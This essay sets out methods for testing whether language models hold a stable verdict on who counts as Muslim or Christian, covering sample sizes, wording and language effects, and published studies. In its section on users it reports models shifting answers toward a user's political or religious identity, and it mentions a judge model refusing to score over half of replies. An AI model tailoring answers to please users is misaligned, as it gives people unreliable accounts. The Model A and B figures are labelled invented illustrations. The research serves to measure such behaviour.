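The Druze are a community in Syria, Lebanon and Israel whose religion grew out of Shia Islam in the eleventh century. Most do not call themselves Muslims, although some Muslim authorities consider them Muslim. A model that accepts people's descriptions of themselves should count Ahmadis as Muslims and usually exclude Druze, while one that classifies a religion by its origins should include both. For the word "Christian", the disputed group is the Latter-day Saints, and Catholics take the place of Sunnis.

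The questions about Sunnis and Hindus reveal only crude faults, because their answers are obvious. A model that leans strongly towards "No" may still answer "Yes" about Sunnis nearly every time. The lean will show up on the invented sect, where the model has little other information to use. The researcher can also describe the sect and change one fact at a time. If the model starts to count the sect as Muslim once the researcher adds that its members call themselves Muslims, self-identification probably decides the model's answer.

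### How many replies are enough

Suppose that a model replies n times, independently, to one question under one set of conditions, and that a share p of the replies places the group inside the religion. The 95% margin of error is about

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is widest when p is 50%. In that case, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 96 replies, five points about 385, and three points nearly 1,070. Estimating the difference between two conditions with the same precision takes twice as many replies in each condition. If a model never answers "No" in 100 replies, the true share of "No" could still be as high as 3%.

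These figures cover only the randomness of sampling. Suppose a researcher tries ten rewordings of the question, and the share of replies favoring inclusion has a standard deviation of 20 points across them. The margin of error on the average is then about 14 points, however many replies she collects for each wording. With forty wordings, it would fall to about six. A researcher who can collect 1,000 replies will therefore usually learn more from 50 wordings with 20 replies each than from one wording with 1,000.

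The basic test needs only 6,300 replies. It has nine questions, covering five groups for "Muslim" and four for "Christian" (Catholics, Hindus, Latter-day Saints and an invented sect). Each question has two wordings in each of three formats, plus one indirect task, which makes 63 conditions at 100 replies each. Adding four languages and four kinds of user multiplies the total by 16, to about 100,000 replies. Measuring answer-token probabilities instead takes only one reading per prompt.

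A test this large will also produce some differences by chance. When Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models for a preferred school of Islamic law, the usual 5% threshold would have given about one false positive even if no model had a preference, so they divided the threshold by 26. The same correction applies here, and real differences are easier to detect if the researcher chooses only a few comparisons in advance.

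### How consistent models have been

The most reassuring evidence comes from Moore, Deshpande and Yang's *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). They put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and compared the answers across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The larger models were fairly consistent on all of these. On paraphrases and related questions, where the researchers also tested people, these models were as consistent as the human participants.

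Membership questions are less likely to benefit, because the models were less consistent on controversial topics. On the study's scale, 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal. Llama 3's answers to related questions scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Religious freedom was also among the inconsistent topics. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia immoral and still want it legal. A model could also score a perfect 0 without favoring either answer, by giving "Yes" a probability of 50% after every paraphrase.

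A year later, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave five models 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the answers, and asked for either the number of an answer or its full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose citizens had answered the same questions. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Moore and colleagues mostly changed the wording of the question, whereas Khan and colleagues changed how the answers were presented, which is also where Won and colleagues found position lock.

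Khan and colleagues also repeated an earlier test of whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model's answers produced a ranking of the 11 countries. When the researchers added "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison. They concluded that such rankings are largely a product of how the question is asked. That conclusion may be too strong, because they presented every pair in both orders, so the order of the options alone can't explain the forced-choice ranking.

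Question format can also reverse a model's answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested a single business proposition in three formats. GPT-4o-mini answered "No" almost every time when the choice was yes or no, but leaned towards "Yes" on a five-point scale and on a scale from 0 to 100. Another model, o4-mini, was fairly consistent across the three. There were only 20 replies per format, but that is enough to detect a reversal this large.

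The closest experiment to the combined test concerns human rights. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven more languages. Models rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), and also answered in a paragraph that a judge model rated on the same scale. The two formats agreed well for Qwen 2.5 and poorly for Llama 3.3. On 20 of the scenarios, none of the 11 models differed significantly from four human raters when choosing a number, but nine did when writing freely, mostly by accepting more restrictions. With so few raters and scenarios, the numeric result is weak evidence that the models agreed with people. The free-text result is a better reason to doubt that numeric ratings predict what users will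 read.

Researchers disagree on which way forced choice pushes answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which models' choices became almost random after researchers corrected for the effects of answer order and labels, and another in which cultural differences grew when models answered without a list of options.

### When the language changes the answer

Samway and colleagues also found that most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, the most extreme case, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how well answers suited Arab culture, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 out of 5 in Arabic and 3.26 in English. The paper argues that a model that really held a value would express it in any language.

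*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It describes a survey about a person who has never skied but has studied textbooks and videos. In the survey, 68% of Japanese speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. In a second story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. Only 17% of Japanese speakers said this person knows how to sing well, compared with 79% of English speakers. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the Japanese and English expressions stand for different concepts. A model that answered differently in the two languages would be using each correctly but would fail a test of consistency between languages.

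That explanation is less convincing for Ahmadis. Urdu, Indonesian and English all use forms of the same Arabic word for "Muslim", and opinion differs greatly between countries for reasons that have little to do with vocabulary. A "No" in Urdu may simply reflect what people write in Urdu. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the war in Ukraine, where three models' answers in different languages correlated with public opinion of Russia in the matching countries, at roughly 0.55 to 0.59. If answers about membership follow the same pattern, models should count Ahmadis as Muslims more often in Bengali than in Urdu, because Muslims in Bangladesh were much more likely than those in Pakistan to accept Ahmadis as Muslims in Pew's poll.

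The prompt's language may affect how a model treats religion more than how it treats politics. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), a model built social networks among invented Americans. Changing only the prompt's language had the most effect on how strongly the model grouped people by religion, especially in Hindi, and barely affected grouping by politics. Language can also change which group a model associates with religion. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) reports that Llama 3 attached 94.8% of its religious stereotypes to Arabs in English, but 62.1% to Indians in Hindi. Neither experiment included questions about who belongs to a religion, so the results are a reason to test several languages but don't predict what those tests will find.

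The language of a prompt can override what it says about a country. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models about 14 Arabic-speaking countries, and all 14 received the same answer on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. A researcher who tests only in Arabic might conclude that models treat Lebanese and Saudi users the same, even if the answers differ in English.

Translations need their own check, and *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), a benchmark of associations between Muslims and violence, has a design worth copying. Its paired prompts differ only in the religious identity. Bilingual speakers translated 400 of them into standard Arabic and three dialects, and a second person reviewed each version. The paper's numerical results are placeholders awaiting replication, so they are not evidence about any model or dialect. For membership questions, the reviewer should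 check that "non-Muslim" has no stronger legal meaning in one language than in another.

### When the user changes the answer

Models tend to adjust their answers to the views a user states or seems to hold, which researchers call sycophancy. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of who the user is from the effect of what the user says. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events. Each prompt included the user's political identity (one of nine American groups), an opinion, both, or neither. Three judge models scored each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

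All 13 models moved towards the politics of a user's group when given only a description of the user. Kimi K2.5 moved by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Yet it moved away from opinions that users stated outright, while Llama 3.3, one of the models least affected by identity, followed stated opinions closely. Across the 13 models, sensitivity to identity and sensitivity to opinion had a correlation of −0.76, so testing one can't replace testing the other. Users would also find replies that followed an identity harder to spot, because these showed fewer obvious signs of bias, such as leaving out one side's facts, than replies that followed an opinion.

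Religious identity is harder to separate from opinion. A user who writes "I'm an Ahmadi" almost certainly considers Ahmadis Muslims. A better test includes users whose opinions are less predictable from their identity, such as a Sunni who says she regards Ahmadis as fellow Muslims. In the political study, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b sometimes followed the user's identity when it conflicted with the user's stated opinion. When a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, both models' answers moved almost seven points to the right. The judges agreed less on these replies, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

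The test also needs a user with no connection to the dispute. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sets out a comparison of no user identity, a matching one and a mismatched one, to check whether any description of a user has the same effect. In a question about Ahmadis, the mismatched user could be a Finnish Lutheran. Results from tests that give no user information, such as Israelsen and colleagues' study of conversion advice, may not hold for a chatbot that remembers its users.

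### Several verdicts, deference or a different sense

Suppose a model is asked whether Ahmadis are Muslims, and it answers "No" to a Sunni in Lahore and "Yes" to an Ahmadi in Manchester. The first answer may be based on the legal definition of "Muslim" and the second on self-identification, in which case both would be correct.

To test this, the researcher specifies the sense of the question. For both users, she asks the model whether Ahmadis call themselves Muslims, whether Pakistan's constitution defines them as Muslims, and whether belief in a prophet after Muhammad puts a person outside Islam. The first two answers should be the same for everyone because these are matters of fact. If the third answer is also the same for both users, a change of sense is a good explanation for the original difference. If the third answer still differs between users, the model is taking different sides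 in the doctrinal dispute.

It may be doing so out of deference, by which I mean only that the user's apparent views affect the answer.

 

An indirect task for a general audience can help to detect whether a model is changing its answer to suit the user. If the model counts Ahmadis as Muslims in a profile of a town for an international encyclopedia, no matter which user asks for it, then it probably has one default and departs from it when a user seems to want something else.

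A third possibility is that the model's answer depends on the language of the question. It might count Ahmadis as Muslims in every format in English but in none in Urdu, whoever is asking. Because an Urdu prompt also suggests a Pakistani user, the researcher has to separate language from location by testing English prompts for a user in Lahore and Urdu prompts for one in Manchester. If the answer follows the language in both cases, the researcher can reasonably report two answers, each limited to its language. Averaging them, or calling either one the model's real view, would be misleading. A bilingual person who affirmed in one language and denied in another that a prophet could come after Muhammad would be contradicting herself, even if the two languages used different vocabulary.

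### What the patterns support

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict in every format, wording and language, and for every user | A latent verdict | Whether a general rule, such as accepting self-identification, explains it |
| A report of disagreement in free answers, but "Yes" when forced | A default sense of the word or a leaning, but not yet a latent verdict | Indirect tasks and the invented sect |
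| Verdicts that flip with the wording | A format artifact | Whether the new wording changed the meaning |
| Refusal of the direct question, but inclusion in indirect tasks | A working default of inclusion | Other tasks, in case the model repeated a familiar phrase |
| Verdicts that follow the user's language or identity | A change of sense, deference or separate verdicts | The same questions with the sense fixed |

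Two invented models illustrate how this works. They are given no information about the user, and each percentage below comes from 200 replies in English, so the margin of error is at most seven points.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Are Ahmadis Muslim?", forced: places them inside Islam | 96% | 10% |
| "Are Ahmadis non-Muslims?", forced: places them inside Islam | 92% | 85% |
| Neutral option: chooses "Disputed" | 90% | 98% |
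| Free answer: reports the disagreement | 94% | 91% |
| Profile of a town: counts Ahmadis as Muslims | 95% | 52% |
| Invented sect, plain forced question: places it inside Islam | 30% | 11% |

Someone who used only the first question or only free answers would be wrong about one of the models. They would conclude from the first question that Model A includes Ahmadis and Model B excludes them, or from free answers that both models are neutral, because the difference between 94% and 91% is well within the margin of error.

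Model B usually answers "No" even when the question is negated, where that answer places Ahmadis inside Islam. Its answers about Ahmadis are much like its answers about a made-up sect, and it includes Ahmadis in the town's Muslim population about half the time. The test found a strong tendency to answer "No" but no underlying judgment about whether Ahmadis are Muslims.

Model A includes Ahmadis in both wordings and in the indirect task, and treats them very differently from the invented sect. This is good evidence of a latent verdict, although the model's free answers almost never state one. If the model also includes the invented sect 94% of the time once the prompt adds that its members call themselves Muslims, the verdict probably comes from a rule about self-identification.

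### What to publish

On 25 December 2020, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had issued notices to Google and Wikipedia over Ahmadi content. According to Dawn's *PTA issues notices to Google, Wikipedia for 'disseminating sacrilegious content'* (2020), the regulator objected to search results for "present khalifa of Islam", an Ahmadi edition of the Quran in Google's app store, and Wikipedia articles that portrayed Mirza Masroor Ahmad, the leader of the larger Ahmadi branch, as a Muslim. *Pakistan threatens legal action against Google, Wikipedia* (Chabba, 2020) quotes the regulator's threat of further action under a 2016 law on electronic crimes if the companies did not comply.

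The regulator pursued individuals as well as large companies. Amnesty International's *Pakistan persecution of Ahmadis must end* (2021) quotes Amjad Mahmood Khan, an Ahmadi lawyer in the United States, who received a notice giving him 24 hours to take down an American website or face possible prosecution and fines. In February 2023, Pakistan blocked Wikipedia for a few days over "sacrilegious content". Religion Unplugged's *Pakistan Encroaches On International Ahmadi Web Site Content* notes that the regulator never named the offending pages, so the connection with the earlier complaint is uncertain.

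The complaint about Wikipedia concerned articles that described a man as a Muslim by default, without anyone having asked whether Ahmadis are Muslims. A model that writes his biography has to make the same choice. A published claim about what the model "believes" could attract the same attention, and a headline saying that a popular chatbot considers Ahmadis non-Muslims could give their opponents something to quote, even if the result came from the order of two words.

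Researchers should therefore not report a forced "No" as the model's belief. They can report how often the model answered "No", along with its version and the prompt. To claim that the model has an underlying verdict, they need to show that its answers agree under opposite wordings, that it gives a verdict in at least one format that doesn't require one, and that its answers differ clearly from those it gives about the invented sect. If they tested only in English, they should limit the claim to English.

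Readers also need enough detail to check the claim:

- the exact prompts and translations, the date, the model version, the interface, and the settings for temperature and reasoning;
- separate counts for each wording, order, language and user, including refusals and reports of disagreement;
- the probability outside the answer words, wherever the result relies on answer-token probabilities;
- the judge model's instructions, its agreement with human readers, and how often it refused to score a reply;
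- every comparison the researcher made, including those that showed nothing.

Refusals by the judge model can be a serious problem. Claude Sonnet 4, the first judge Samway and colleagues tried, declined to score more than half of the replies. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before running a test, which would make it harder to try ten formats and publish only the most striking result.

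For Model B, an accurate summary would be, "In English, when required to choose, the model placed Ahmadis inside Islam in 10% of replies to one wording and 85% of replies to the opposite wording. We found no stable verdict." For Model A, it would be, "In English, the model usually reported the dispute when it could answer freely, but counted Ahmadis as Muslims when a task required a choice."
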